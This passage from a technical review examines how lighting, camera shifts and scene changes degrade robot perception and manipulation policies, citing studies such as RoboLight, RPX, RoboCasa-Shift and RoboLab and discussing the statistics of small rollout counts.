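In *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World* (2024), Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues compared door detectors with and without training in the building where the robot works. A service robot recorded 3,669 images in a classroom building, an office floor, a laboratory and a private home. The researchers trained three kinds of network to find doors and tell whether they were open or closed.

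The researchers trained their general detector on about 3,000 photos taken by people and 5,457 images rendered from a robot's viewpoint in scans of real homes. None of these images came from the buildings used in the tests. They then adapted the detector to each building by retraining it on 15% to 75% of that building's daytime images, and set aside a random 25% for the daytime test. In two of the buildings, they also recorded a separate set of images at night.

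The table gives the percentage of doors that the detectors found and correctly classified as open or closed, averaged over the three networks.

| Detector | Classrooms, day | Classrooms, night | Offices, day | Offices, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 38 | 37 | 30 | 34 |
| Adapted with 15% of the images | 67 | 47 | 66 | 51 |
| Adapted with 75% of the images | 87 | 57 | 85 | 68 |

Labelling 15% of a building's images, or about 80, took half an hour and greatly improved the daytime scores. Much of the gain disappeared at night. In the classrooms, adapting with 75% of the images added 49 points by day but only 20 at night. The general detector did about equally well by day and at night, so the doors themselves were not much harder to recognise in the dark. The adapted detectors apparently depended on how the building looked in daylight.

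However, the random split probably exaggerates the drop. The robot took one image per second, so many daytime test images closely resemble training images from the same run, whereas the night images come from a new run. Some of the drop might also have appeared on a new daytime run. A year later, the robot drove through the office corridor again in daylight, and the detector adapted with 75% of the original images scored 72%, down from 85%. But Antonazzi and colleagues deliberately chose harder views for this run, so it is still unclear how much of the loss at night was due to light.

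They also adapted detectors with images from other buildings and tested them in a new one, which is close to a leave-one-venue-out test. A few images from the other buildings improved performance slightly, but adding more reduced it. They give no figures for this experiment, although it best matches the situation of a team travelling to a new hall.

Camera position mattered too. Before any adaptation, two of the three networks did better after training only on the rendered robot views than after training only on real photos, in which the photographer had usually centred the door. In the classrooms, one network scored 31% after training on the rendered views and 3% after training on the photos. Evidently, slightly artificial images from the robot's viewpoint can be better training material than realistic images from a different one.

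### Six tasks on scenes that change

Distribution shift can also occur within a single place, because a robot changes the scene as it works. In *Same Scene, Different Story*, Jaykumar P, Kadosh and colleagues (2026) built the RPX benchmark by recording 100 indoor and outdoor scenes before, during and after someone rearranged the objects. One person carried a depth camera through each scene in place of a robot, while another wore a head camera and moved the objects by hand.

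It covers six tasks: estimating distances from single images, estimating them from video, tracking objects, working out how the camera moved between two images, finding an object from a written description, and finding one from a reference picture. Jaykumar P and colleagues tested 49 existing models without training any of them on the scenes. Some models were tested on more than one task, for a total of 65 evaluations.

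They summarise each evaluation with two numbers. Worst-phase quality, J_min, is calculated as follows:

1. Convert each measure of performance to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each scene and phase, take the geometric mean of the measures. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63, so good results on two measures cannot hide a failure on the third.
3. Average over the scenes and keep the score of the worst phase.

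Phase robustness, Φ, is close to 1 if the phase makes little difference. With K measures and P phases, it is

Φ = (|E| / |H + E|)^(1/r), where r is the smaller of K and P − 1

H is a matrix of the variation between the phases' averages, and E is a matrix of the remaining variation within scenes. The vertical bars denote determinants. With a single measure, Φ is E / (H + E), the share of the variation within scenes that the phase does not explain. Jaykumar P and colleagues treat a Φ of 0.86 or less as a large effect.

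A low Φ can result from a small loss of quality. If quality fell by exactly 0.02 in every scene, no other variation would remain, so E and Φ would both be zero. Similarly, the tracker SAM 2 Long has a Φ of 0.69, which counts as a large effect, but its quality is 0.98 before the objects move, 0.96 while they move and 0.99 afterwards. A loss of that size would matter little to most robots.

The table compares the model with the best worst-phase quality and the model with the highest Φ in each task.

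| Task | Best quality | J_min | Φ | Most stable | J_min | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, single images | Metric3D V2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | HyDen | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Distance, video | VGGT | 0.70 | 0.77 | VGGT | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Tracking | SAM 2 Long | 0.96 | 0.69 | GSAM2 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Camera movement | DA3 | 0.38 | 0.87 | DUSt3R | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Object from description | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.57 | 0.62 | Florence 2 (0.77B) | 0.14 | 0.98 |
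| Object from picture | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | Florence 2 (0.23B) | 0.02 | 0.96 |

No evaluation reached both a J_min of 0.75 and a Φ of 0.86. Florence 2 is stable mainly because it does badly in every phase, so Φ is informative only for a model that already works reasonably well. The camera-movement scores leave out the hardest phase because that task assumes nothing in the scene moves.

On video, VGGT and DA3 both have an average quality of 0.72, but the average can lead to the wrong choice because their scores change once the objects move. Before anyone touches the objects, DA3 scores 0.78 and VGGT 0.70. While the objects are moving, DA3 drops to 0.64 and VGGT scores 0.73. A team that tested only on undisturbed scenes would choose DA3, which is the weaker model during handling.

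During handling, all ten video models also had relative distance errors 2.0 to 4.4 times as large as before at 0.3 to 1 metre, the range in which a robot grasps things. Some of this increase may be measurement error, because the depth camera that supplied the reference distances may be less reliable at that range.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was better than the 2-billion version at finding objects from descriptions, with a J_min of 0.57 against 0.43, but its Φ was lower, at 0.62 against 0.85. Of the ten models that estimate distance from a single image, the largest, with 17.6 billion parameters, had the lowest quality.

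The type of prompt made a clearer difference. The tracker SAM 3.1 had a J_min of 0.87 when prompted with a box around the object and 0.72 when prompted with a text label. Its Φ, however, was lower with the box (0.50) than with the label (0.62). A team should therefore test a model with the same type of prompt the robot will use.

RPX varies viewpoint, framing and lighting between phases, so it does not isolate the effect of lighting. Jaykumar P and colleagues also group the scenes by difficulty rather than location, so their scores do not show how much a model's performance drops from one location to another.

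### Ball detectors under different light and backgrounds

A smaller study varied the light and the background separately. Barboza, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking ResNet Backbones in RT-DETR*, trained the RT-DETR detector on public images of blue, green, orange and white balls. They excluded red balls because red and orange looked too similar, particularly in artificial or reduced light. They used four versions of ResNet, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The number in each version's name is its layer count.

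After training, they filmed moving balls with a webcam in full and low light and against white and black backgrounds. The table shows the average confidence over the four colours.

| Version | Full light | Low light | White background | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| ResNet34 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
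| ResNet101 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

For three of the four versions, the black background reduced confidence much more than low light did. ResNet50 had the highest confidence in full light and on white, but its confidence fell the most on black. The deepest network, ResNet101, was not the most robust to the background change.

Barboza and colleagues conclude that light and background affect confidence more than accuracy, since most versions identified the colours almost perfectly. Low confidence can still be a problem, however. On the black background, ResNet50 classified all 12 of its orange-ball detections correctly, but its average confidence was only 0.55, so a robot with Rhoban's threshold of 0.6 would probably reject many of them.

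The accuracy figures also seem to leave out balls that the detector missed. The number of detections ranges from 8 blue balls for ResNet50 on black to 36 on white, and all of them count as correct. If the 8 came from a clip of similar length, the detector missed the ball in many frames and still scored 100%.

A few combinations of network, ball colour and lighting performed badly. In full light, ResNet34 classified only 17 of 49 blue-ball detections correctly, but in low light it got all 20 right. The same failure appears in the background test with an identical average confidence, so both results probably come from the same footage. A version of ResNet50 trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, got 25 of 45 white balls right in low light.

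Barboza and colleagues report that dropout made the detectors more stable across backgrounds, but their confidence figures are weak evidence of a general benefit. When those figures are averaged over the ball colours, dropout narrowed the gap between white and black backgrounds for ResNet18 and ResNet50 but widened it for the other two detectors. One of these, ResNet34, had no gap without dropout only because its trouble with the blue ball lowered its score on white.

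The training images already included reduced light and both background colours. The study shows how sensitive the detectors were to each condition, but a hall with unfamiliar lamps and surfaces could affect them more.

### What a recording leaves out

In a recording, the next frame is the same whether or not the detector found the ball, so a test on recorded images cannot measure how errors build up during a run.

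Average accuracy shows little about when the misses occur. Two detectors could each score 90% on a 30-second recording of 900 frames, even if one misses the ball in every tenth frame and the other misses it in 90 consecutive frames. A filter can easily fill the single-frame gaps, but the consecutive misses leave the robot without a ball detection for three seconds.

A detector with modest average accuracy can also be good enough for the task. Antonazzi and colleagues' robot drove through the classrooms at night and took a majority vote over all its detections of each door to decide whether it was open or closed. In single night-time images, detectors adapted with 15% of the daytime images got 47% of the doors right on average. With one of these detectors, the robot's majority vote gave the correct state for 89% of the doors.

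The vote worked well because most of the errors were missed doors, which do not count in a vote. The detectors reported the wrong state for only about 4% of doors, so correct votes outnumbered wrong ones by roughly 12 to 1. The robot also had a map of the doors, and none opened or closed during the run. The same detector would be far less useful for a task that depends on a single image.

Jaykumar P and colleagues have yet to test whether models with a higher J_min or Φ make a robot more successful at handling objects.

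## Controlled experiments with physical robots

Recorded images cannot show whether a perception error makes a robot fail, so some researchers change the conditions around a real robot and count how often it still completes its task. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations collected under one condition, such as white light from the ceiling.
2. Run it from a planned set of starting positions under that condition and count the successes.
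3. Change one factor, for instance by dimming the lamps, and run the same policy from the same positions.
4. Compare the two counts.

When an experiment changes only one factor, any difference in performance beyond chance comes from that factor. The experiments below use robot arms at a table or a humanoid that stands still, so they show how policies react to a change in their images, but not how much performance a soccer robot or a drone loses at a competition venue.

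Conditions that aren't being tested are hard to keep constant, because a person usually has to put the objects back after each rollout. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets researchers control a shared fleet of ten robots over the internet. Three kinds of tester ran the same two tasks: people who had collected the training data, newcomers who had read only the instructions, and developers of the models. The developers got better results because they noticed which object positions worked and kept returning to them. The newcomers' results were less stable. RoboChallenge now lays a stored image over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

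### RoboLight

Jin and colleagues built a closed box for RoboLight that is about 2 metres long and 1.1 metres wide and high. Each of the box's eight lamps gives up to 320 lux at the centre. One camera records the robot arm from the side and another is mounted on its wrist.

To collect data, a person guides the arm through a task by hand. The robot then repeats the recorded movement under each lighting condition, playing it backwards in between to reset the scene. The resulting 2,800 recordings cover three tasks, each designed around one property of light:

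- **Colour.** The robot stacks a red, a green and a blue cube in that order.
- **Direction.** It hangs a dark ring on a Y-shaped stand, and both cast shadows that move with the lamp.
- **Intensity.** It puts three silver objects with matte, glossy and metallic surfaces into a basket and leaves three matte black ones behind. The light is 140, 700 or 1,400 lux.

Because the movements match, Jin and colleagues can mix corresponding raw images from two lighting conditions, I₁ and I₂:

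I = λ I₁ + (1 − λ) I₂, with λ between 0 and 1

Changing λ in steps of 0.01 produced 196,000 synthetic recordings. Suppose a pixel has a raw brightness of 0.04 under the left lamp and 0.64 under the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An equal mixture gives 0.34, which an ordinary image with typical compression stores as 156. The two ordinary images would store 59 and 208, which average to only 134, so mixing them makes the pixel too dark.

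To check the synthetic recordings, the researchers used them to train Diffusion Policy, a common method that generates a sequence of arm movements by starting with random numbers and removing noise step by step. They trained a second copy on real recordings under the same light. In 20 rollouts per task, training on synthetic data led to 13, 16 and 5 successes, and training on real data led to 14, 19 and 7. Jin and colleagues call these results comparable, but the synthetic data led to slightly fewer successes on every task, and 60 rollouts with each kind of data are too few to rule out a real loss of ten points.

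They then tested Diffusion Policy under three lighting changes, halving either the blue component of the lamps' colour, the light from the right-hand side, or the overall intensity. The table shows how many of 20 stacking rollouts completed each stage. The figures in brackets are the average distance between the cube's true position and the position the policy predicted when the gripper closed.

| Light | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube (task complete) |
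|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 16 (12 mm) | 14 (13 mm) | 14 (6 mm) |
| Less blue | 16 (16 mm) | 8 (22 mm) | 8 (13 mm) |
| Less from the right | 11 (27 mm) | 6 (27 mm) | 2 (15 mm) |
| Half intensity | 10 (25 mm) | 5 (19 mm) | 4 (16 mm) |

Stacking was the most sensitive of the three tasks. Changing the light's colour caused the most consistent drop in performance across the tasks, although the other two changes caused larger drops in stacking. After the colour change, the robot handled the red cube as well as before but often failed with the green one. The training light for this task was purple, which contains little green for that cube to reflect.

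In most failures, the gripper closed beside a cube and the robot then tried to stack with nothing in its grip. The position errors were larger under every change of light, so the policy was probably misjudging where the cubes were. But the size of the error does not predict how harmful each change was. After placing the red cube, the robot succeeded with the green one about half the time under each of the three changes, although the average error ranged from 19 to 27 millimetres.

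Jin and colleagues warn that they ran only 20 rollouts for each combination of task and lighting change, 180 in all, so differences in the objects' starting positions may have influenced the results.

### How much 20 rollouts can show

If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 rollouts, its measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 30% to 70%. For a success rate p and n rollouts, the margin is roughly

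1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, points out that it takes about 100 rollouts to reduce the margin of error in a measured success rate to ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many rollouts.

Fisher's exact test compares two counts by calculating how often chance would divide the successes at least as unevenly if the condition made no difference. For the stacking task, this probability, the p-value, is 0.0002 for less light from the right, 0.004 for half intensity and 0.11 for less blue. The first two would remain significant after a correction for all nine comparisons in the experiment. The apparent effect of less blue light on stacking could easily be due to chance. The test cannot detect a systematic difference between sessions, such as harder starting positions on one day.

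Smaller drops need many more rollouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts in each condition. For a drop from 70% to 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 100. A drop from 70% to 30% needs only about 20 by the same formula, so experiments of RoboLight's size can reliably find only very large effects. Cowling simulated the problem for a drop from 50% to 30%. Fisher's test detected it 5% of the time with 10 rollouts per condition and 36% of the time with 40.

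Starting the robot from the same positions in both conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. The researcher compares the two results for each position, and only positions where the results differ provide information about the effect of the change. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. That figure applies when 25% of the positions fail only under the new lighting and 5% fail only under the old.

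Pairing trials by position doesn't help if success depends more on luck than on position. Cowling ran the same policy twice by mistake, ten minutes apart, in similar dim light and from the same ten positions. It succeeded seven times in each run, but the outcomes matched at only six positions, about as many as expected by chance.

### Dim light, extra lamps and coloured light

In *U-DiT Policy*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared a standard Diffusion Policy with their own version, U-DiT, which uses a different network to remove noise. The table shows successes in five rollouts.

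| Task | Light | Standard | U-DiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | Normal | 5 | 5 |
| | Weak | 2 | 4 |
| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Close a laptop | Normal | 5 | 5 |
| | Weak | 1 | 3 |
| | None | 0 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that U-DiT copes better with changes in light, but their counts are too small to show it. In the block task in weak light, U-DiT succeeded in four of five rollouts and the standard policy in two of five. Given six successes in total, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much more than half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.52). Adding the laptop task gives seven successes against three, out of ten rollouts each, and p is still 0.18. With only five rollouts per policy, the difference has to be at least four successes for p to fall below 0.05.

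There is better evidence that weak light hurt the standard policy, which fell from ten successes in ten rollouts to three in ten over the two tasks (p = 0.003). But the perfect score was probably lucky, since the same policy succeeded in only 27 of 40 rollouts on these tasks in the paper's main experiment, also in normal light. Compared with that result, three out of ten gives p = 0.07. U-DiT succeeded in 36 of 40 rollouts in the main experiment, so it was already better in normal light, and its lead in weak light doesn't necessarily mean it is more robust.

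In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison on a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. They tested three encoders, the part of a policy that turns images into features, and kept the rest of the policy and its training the same. One was their own encoder, CAIP, which was trained on videos of human hands. Each policy ran 12 rollouts per task from the same grid of starting positions. The researchers either added a lamp that cast shadows across the tabletop or dimmed the usual light. The table gives average scores in percent over three tasks.

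| Encoder | Normal light | Extra lamp | Dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81 | 51 | 43 |
| MVP | 52 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 ViT | 36 | 22 | 24 |

The extra lamp hurt MVP more than dimming did. In a task with a soap dispenser, MVP's score fell from 94% to 8% under the lamp, while CAIP's fell from 100% to 94%. The lamp therefore did not make the task impossible, for example by hiding the dispenser in glare.

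Which encoder is most robust depends on the measure. CAIP scored highest in every condition, but in dimmed light it kept only 53% of its normal score. Qwen, whose normal score was much lower, kept 67%.

Sharma and colleagues call the scores success rates, although the scores include partial credit on two of the three tasks. In the folding task, each completed fold earns a quarter of a point and a finished pair of shorts earns a full point. A score of 8% over 12 rollouts could therefore mean one finished pair, or four folds and no finished pair. In the third task, turning on a lamp, there is no partial credit. CAIP completed it 9 times out of 12 in normal light, 3 times with the extra lamp (p = 0.04) and 4 times in dimmed light (p = 0.10).

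Coloured light is a particular problem when the robot has to tell similar objects apart. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes tests of several policies under lighting that drastically changed the colours of the scene, with 25 rollouts per task. Performance fell most on tasks that required the robot to pick out specific blocks. Each lighting condition had only five rollouts per task, too few to tell which condition was the most harmful.

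### Changing the room or changing the image

Switching off lamps can affect policies of the same type differently. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a standard test box for robot arms. When its developers switched off the lamps inside and relied on the room's ceiling light, an ACT policy, which predicts a short sequence of movements at a time, folded a towel in 1 of 15 rollouts (7%), compared with 9 of 15 (60%) with the lamps on (p = 0.005). This was the most striking result from three tasks, so luck may have exaggerated it.

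Cowling also tested ACT, along with Diffusion Policy and two VLAs, on a task in which the robot had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling found almost no change in success when the light on the table fell to less than a tenth of its normal level.

| Policy | Successes in normal light | Successes in low light |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
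| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19, so a moderate loss remains possible. Automatic exposure also kept the images from getting much darker, so the result is little evidence of how well these policies would perform on dark images.

In 2024, Davies and colleagues instead changed the camera's exposure setting, which altered the images directly. They tested three tasks at ten settings, with 20 to 50 rollouts at each. The table gives success rates in percent for a standard Diffusion Policy trained at an exposure setting of 120.

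| Task | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 75 | 40 | 17 | 0 |
| Pick small cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Pick big cube | 31 | 61 | 67 | 100 | 59 | 45 | 38 | 32 |

No task had its best result at the training setting. Davies and colleagues ran tests at different times of day, so the room light may have varied too. The drops to zero are too large for that to matter much, but the exact shape of each curve is unreliable.

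The picking tasks were less sensitive to lighting on average than cup stacking. Davies and colleagues suspect that the picking policies relied heavily on the arm's position readings, because the cubes had started in nearly the same places during training. A policy that has memorised where to reach can succeed in bad light because it hardly uses its camera. A lighting test therefore needs widely varied starting positions, or memorisation may look like robustness.

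Cowling recommends locking the exposure to test a policy's own robustness, and comparing the images with the training recordings instead of reporting only the room's light level. For a competing team, a test with the camera settings it will use at the venue is just as relevant. With automatic exposure, the robot may cope with an evenly dim hall better than Davies and colleagues' results suggest. Cowling did not test glare, hard shadows or flicker.

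### Larger trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, covers 1,800 rollouts on real two-armed robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The team compared policies trained on only one task with policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks.

For each starting position, the team ran all the policies in random order before moving to the next position, so a gradual change in the room's light would affect every policy about equally. The person scoring the rollouts did not know which policy was running. Other people checked about a quarter of the scores and disagreed on success or failure in 2.3% of cases.

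The physical trials included two kinds of distribution shift. In one, the team moved a task to a robot station that had supplied no data for the final training on that task. This was the closest of these experiments to a change of venue. In the other, the team used new objects and added clutter. Broadly trained policies did better overall under these shifts, but the advantage was statistically clear in only two of five individual comparisons, even with 50 rollouts each.

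The team made deliberate lighting changes only in simulation. It also chose shifts that were easy to set up and avoided those that made a large share of rollouts fail, because frequent failures make it hard to tell which policy is better. That is sensible for comparing policies, but the trials therefore provide little evidence about the worst conditions a robot might meet. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

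Some recent lighting tests are larger than those of Wu and Sharma. *GenPA* (2026) uses 50 rollouts per condition to test a robot moving a plug from one port to another. In one condition, the only lamp on is the LED of the phone recording the test. With 50 rollouts, the margin of error on a 50% success rate is about 14 percentage points.

Reporting success counts also helps, because readers can then test differences between policies themselves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives counts and 95% intervals for camera positions absent from training. In a task with a headphone stand, one policy succeeded in 5 of 30 rollouts and another in 14 of 30. The intervals, about 7% to 34% and 30% to 64%, overlap slightly, but Fisher's test on the counts gives p = 0.025 for the difference.

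Researchers often want to add a few rollouts when a result looks promising. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns that this undermines an ordinary significance test, because each extra look at the data is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. In large samples, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%.

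Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that allows a look after every rollout. It works like a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of rollouts, choose a fraction ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. Run both policies and multiply the stake by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, each between 0 and 1.
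4. Stop and declare the new policy better if the stake reaches 20.

If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ = 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 for each pair in which only the new policy succeeds, so eight such pairs in a row raise it from 1 to above 20. The same method can test whether a single policy does better in normal light than in dim light.

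The scores can include partial credit, which usually distinguishes two policies in fewer rollouts than recording only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer rollouts than a standard fixed-size test. Physical tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 rollouts, so this reduction could matter a great deal.

### RoboChallenge's case that VLAs tolerate such changes

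Yakefu and colleagues disagree that small changes in the surroundings are a serious problem for VLAs. They write that models with billions of parameters are inherently more robust to disturbances, and that a changed background or a partly hidden view does not harm today's VLAs. In RoboChallenge, they therefore do not try to control every change in daylight or every small camera movement, and treat these as variation that a good model should handle.

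The claim deserves some weight because Yakefu and colleagues have watched many rollouts. Their first benchmark covered 30 tasks with 10 rollouts each for five sets of models, about 1,500 rollouts in all. Simulation results in *RoboLab* (2026) also offer some support, since the policies handled changes in lighting well.

Their paper has much less direct evidence. They took one input from a typical run, altered or covered parts of the images by hand, and plotted the movements that the vision-language-action models (VLAs) would have made. The movements largely matched those for the original images.

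This proof of concept included no rollouts with altered images, so it cannot show whether the robot would have completed the task. Even a small error in one movement can matter. In RoboLight's stacking task, the gripper closed about a centimetre further from the cubes on average when the light changed, and many more rollouts failed. A difference of that size might be hard to see in a plot of the arm's whole path. A typical run is also easier than one where the robot is already in an unfamiliar position.

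Not all experiments with physical robots fit the claim. When Wu and colleagues changed the table's background, neither of their policies stacked the block in five attempts. Those were small policies trained on 50 demonstrations, so the result does not contradict a claim about vision-language-action models (VLAs). Xing and colleagues did test a VLA, and it often did the wrong task when they moved the camera, but that is a larger change than the slow drift Yakefu and colleagues have in mind.

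RoboChallenge could test the claim properly with its existing robots. Repeating all 30 tasks with a new background would give 300 rollouts in each condition. The best model in the first benchmark succeeded in about 43% of its rollouts, and at that success rate, 300 rollouts per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop of 11 percentage points or more.

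## Tests in simulation

A simulator can return to exactly the same state thousands of times, so it can reveal losses that are too small for most physical tests to detect. Researchers use this to run perturbation suites, sets of tests that change one condition at a time, such as light or camera angle, by set amounts. The method has five steps:

1. Fix a task and check that the policy can complete it under normal conditions.
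2. Choose one factor to change, such as the brightness of the lamps.
3. Set the severity levels before seeing any policy's score. A researcher who chooses them afterwards can make almost any policy look robust or fragile.
4. Run the policy from the same saved starting states under normal conditions and at each level. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so both runs also need the same random seed.
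5. Compare each run with the normal run from the same starting state.

How to interpret the comparison depends on the policy's training data. If the policy was trained in the same simulator, the change being tested is the main distribution shift. If it was trained on real recordings, every simulated image already differs from its training data, and the change being tested adds to that difference.

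### RoboCasa-Shift

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to household tasks in simulated kitchens. They started with 16 tasks and GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA. They kept only the tasks that it completed at least 12 times out of 20 under normal conditions, because a success rate that is already low can't fall much further. Four tasks passed: putting a pan and a sponge in the sink and turning on the water, rinsing the sink, stacking two bowls in a cabinet, and washing lettuce.

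The suite changes four factors, each at three levels:

- **Light.** The simulator scales the intensity of the light to 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 of normal.
- **Camera.** The external view turns by a random angle of up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees. The view from the robot's wrist stays the same.
- **Base.** The robot starts from a slightly wrong place. The typical displacement is 2, 5 or 10 cm, with a typical rotation of 2, 5 or 10 degrees.
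- **Blur.** A filter of strength 1, 2 or 4 blurs the camera images.

Wang and colleagues checked these levels on 156 rendered scenes without running a policy. They then ran GR00T from 20 starting states per task, under normal conditions and under each of the 12 changes, for a total of 1,040 rollouts. GR00T succeeded in 59 of 80 rollouts under normal conditions. The table gives its successes out of 80 under each change. In brackets is the number of rollouts whose outcome differed from the matching normal run.

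| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 58 (13) | 61 (12) | 57 (18) |
| Camera | 59 (8) | 44 (27) | 48 (25) |
| Base | 53 (22) | 47 (26) | 38 (27) |
| Blur | 44 (29) | 18 (47) | 0 (59) |

Dimmer light made almost no difference to the total. At the lowest light level, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 8 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a moderate loss remains possible.

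The net change was small, but at the lowest light level ten rollouts failed that had succeeded in normal light, and eight succeeded that had failed. The paired runs shared a starting state and a random seed, so the light changed these outcomes. It probably affected runs that were already close to the boundary between success and failure, and the eight new successes are not evidence that dim light helps.

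The effect also differed by task. When the base moved, the sink-rinsing task lost 5, 8 and 11 of its 20 rollouts at the three levels, while the pan task lost 1, 4 and 1. The camera shift reduced successes slightly less at 10 degrees than at 6, but the difference is only four rollouts.

The normal runs have the same total, 59 of 80, as the final screening runs used to choose the tasks. If they were the same runs, the selection favoured tasks on which GR00T had been lucky, so the suite slightly overstates the losses.

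RoboCasa-Shift does not show how policies compare. Wang and colleagues also tried SmolVLA and π0, but under normal conditions SmolVLA succeeded in only 1 of 40 rollouts and π0 in only 2, so neither was used in the main test.

### Where in the task the robot failed

The simulator measures each run's progress against an ordered list of steps. For the pan task, the steps are putting the pan in the sink, putting the sponge in the sink and turning on the water. A run that completes m of K steps has a progress of m / K, so a robot that puts only the pan in the sink scores 1/3. The table covers runs that succeeded under normal conditions and failed after the change.

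| Change | New failures | Average progress | Failed before completing the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 0.4 | 10 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Camera, up to 6 degrees | 21 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Camera, up to 10 degrees | 18 | 0.42 | 28% |
| Base, 10 cm and 10 degrees | 24 | 0.34 | 33% |
| Blur, strength 1 | 22 | 0.36 | 36% |
| Blur, strength 2 | 44 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Blur, strength 4 | 59 | 0.00 | 100% |

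Stronger blur clearly stopped the robot earlier. With the strongest blur, it never completed a single step in any of the new failures.

The other differences are less certain. The 6-degree camera change and the weakest blur reduced the number of successes equally, and Wang and colleagues point out that the blurred runs failed earlier. But the difference, 4 early failures out of 21 versus 8 out of 22, could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.31). The first missing step also does not show when the problem began. A poor grip on a bowl, for example, may cause a failure only when the robot tries to put the bowl down.

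### RoboLab

*RoboLab*, a suite from NVIDIA, tests policies trained only on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms. Its lighting tests changed the colour temperature, added strong shadows and varied the intensity 500-fold. The paper's summary reports 90 to 100% success, but of the three policies in its table, only π0.5 stays in that range throughout.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
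|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 97 | 93 | 7 |
| Shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

There is no matching figure for normal light, so π0's scores of zero do not prove that light caused its failures. Its 70% score in dim light does show that it could do the tasks under some conditions.

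Both tasks were also easy. In one, the robot had to put a banana in a bowl, and in the other, a banana and a cube. On RoboLab's full set of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 28% of the time. The banana results therefore show that a good policy can tolerate large changes in lighting on a simple task, but not that it would do so on a difficult one.

Moving the wrist camera hurt all three policies more than moving the external one. To find out which camera positions go with success, *RoboLab* works backwards from the results:

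1. Before each run, the simulator moves the cameras by random amounts.
2. For each camera, a program calculates the displacement d = (distance moved in metres) + (angle turned in radians). A shift of 5 cm and a turn of 10 degrees give 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22.
3. A neural network learns which displacements are most common among successful runs. By Bayes' rule, p(d | success) is proportional to p(success | d) · p(d).
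4. If some displacements came up more often than others, weights correct for this, as though all had been equally likely. The curve p(d | success) then has the same shape as the success rate.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs with a small displacement, 30% with a medium one and 10% with a large one. If all three are equally common, small displacements account for 80 / (80 + 30 + 10), or 67%, of the successes. The curve for the wrist camera had a sharp peak near zero for every policy, while the curve for the external camera was broader.

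The curve shows how success depends on position, but not how often the robot succeeds. A policy with success rates of 8%, 3% and 1% would produce the same curve as in the example. The displacement also combines movement and rotation in one number, so a team could not use it to tell whether to worry more about a camera that slipped 10 cm or one that tilted 6 degrees.

### Earlier suites that found large losses from light

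*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh et al., 2024) tested five robot control methods on 20 simulated tasks, varying 14 factors. Success rates typically fell by 30 to 50% when one factor changed and by at least 75% when all changed together. Lighting, the object's colour and extra objects on the table were among the most harmful factors. The lighting test gave the three lamps a random colour.

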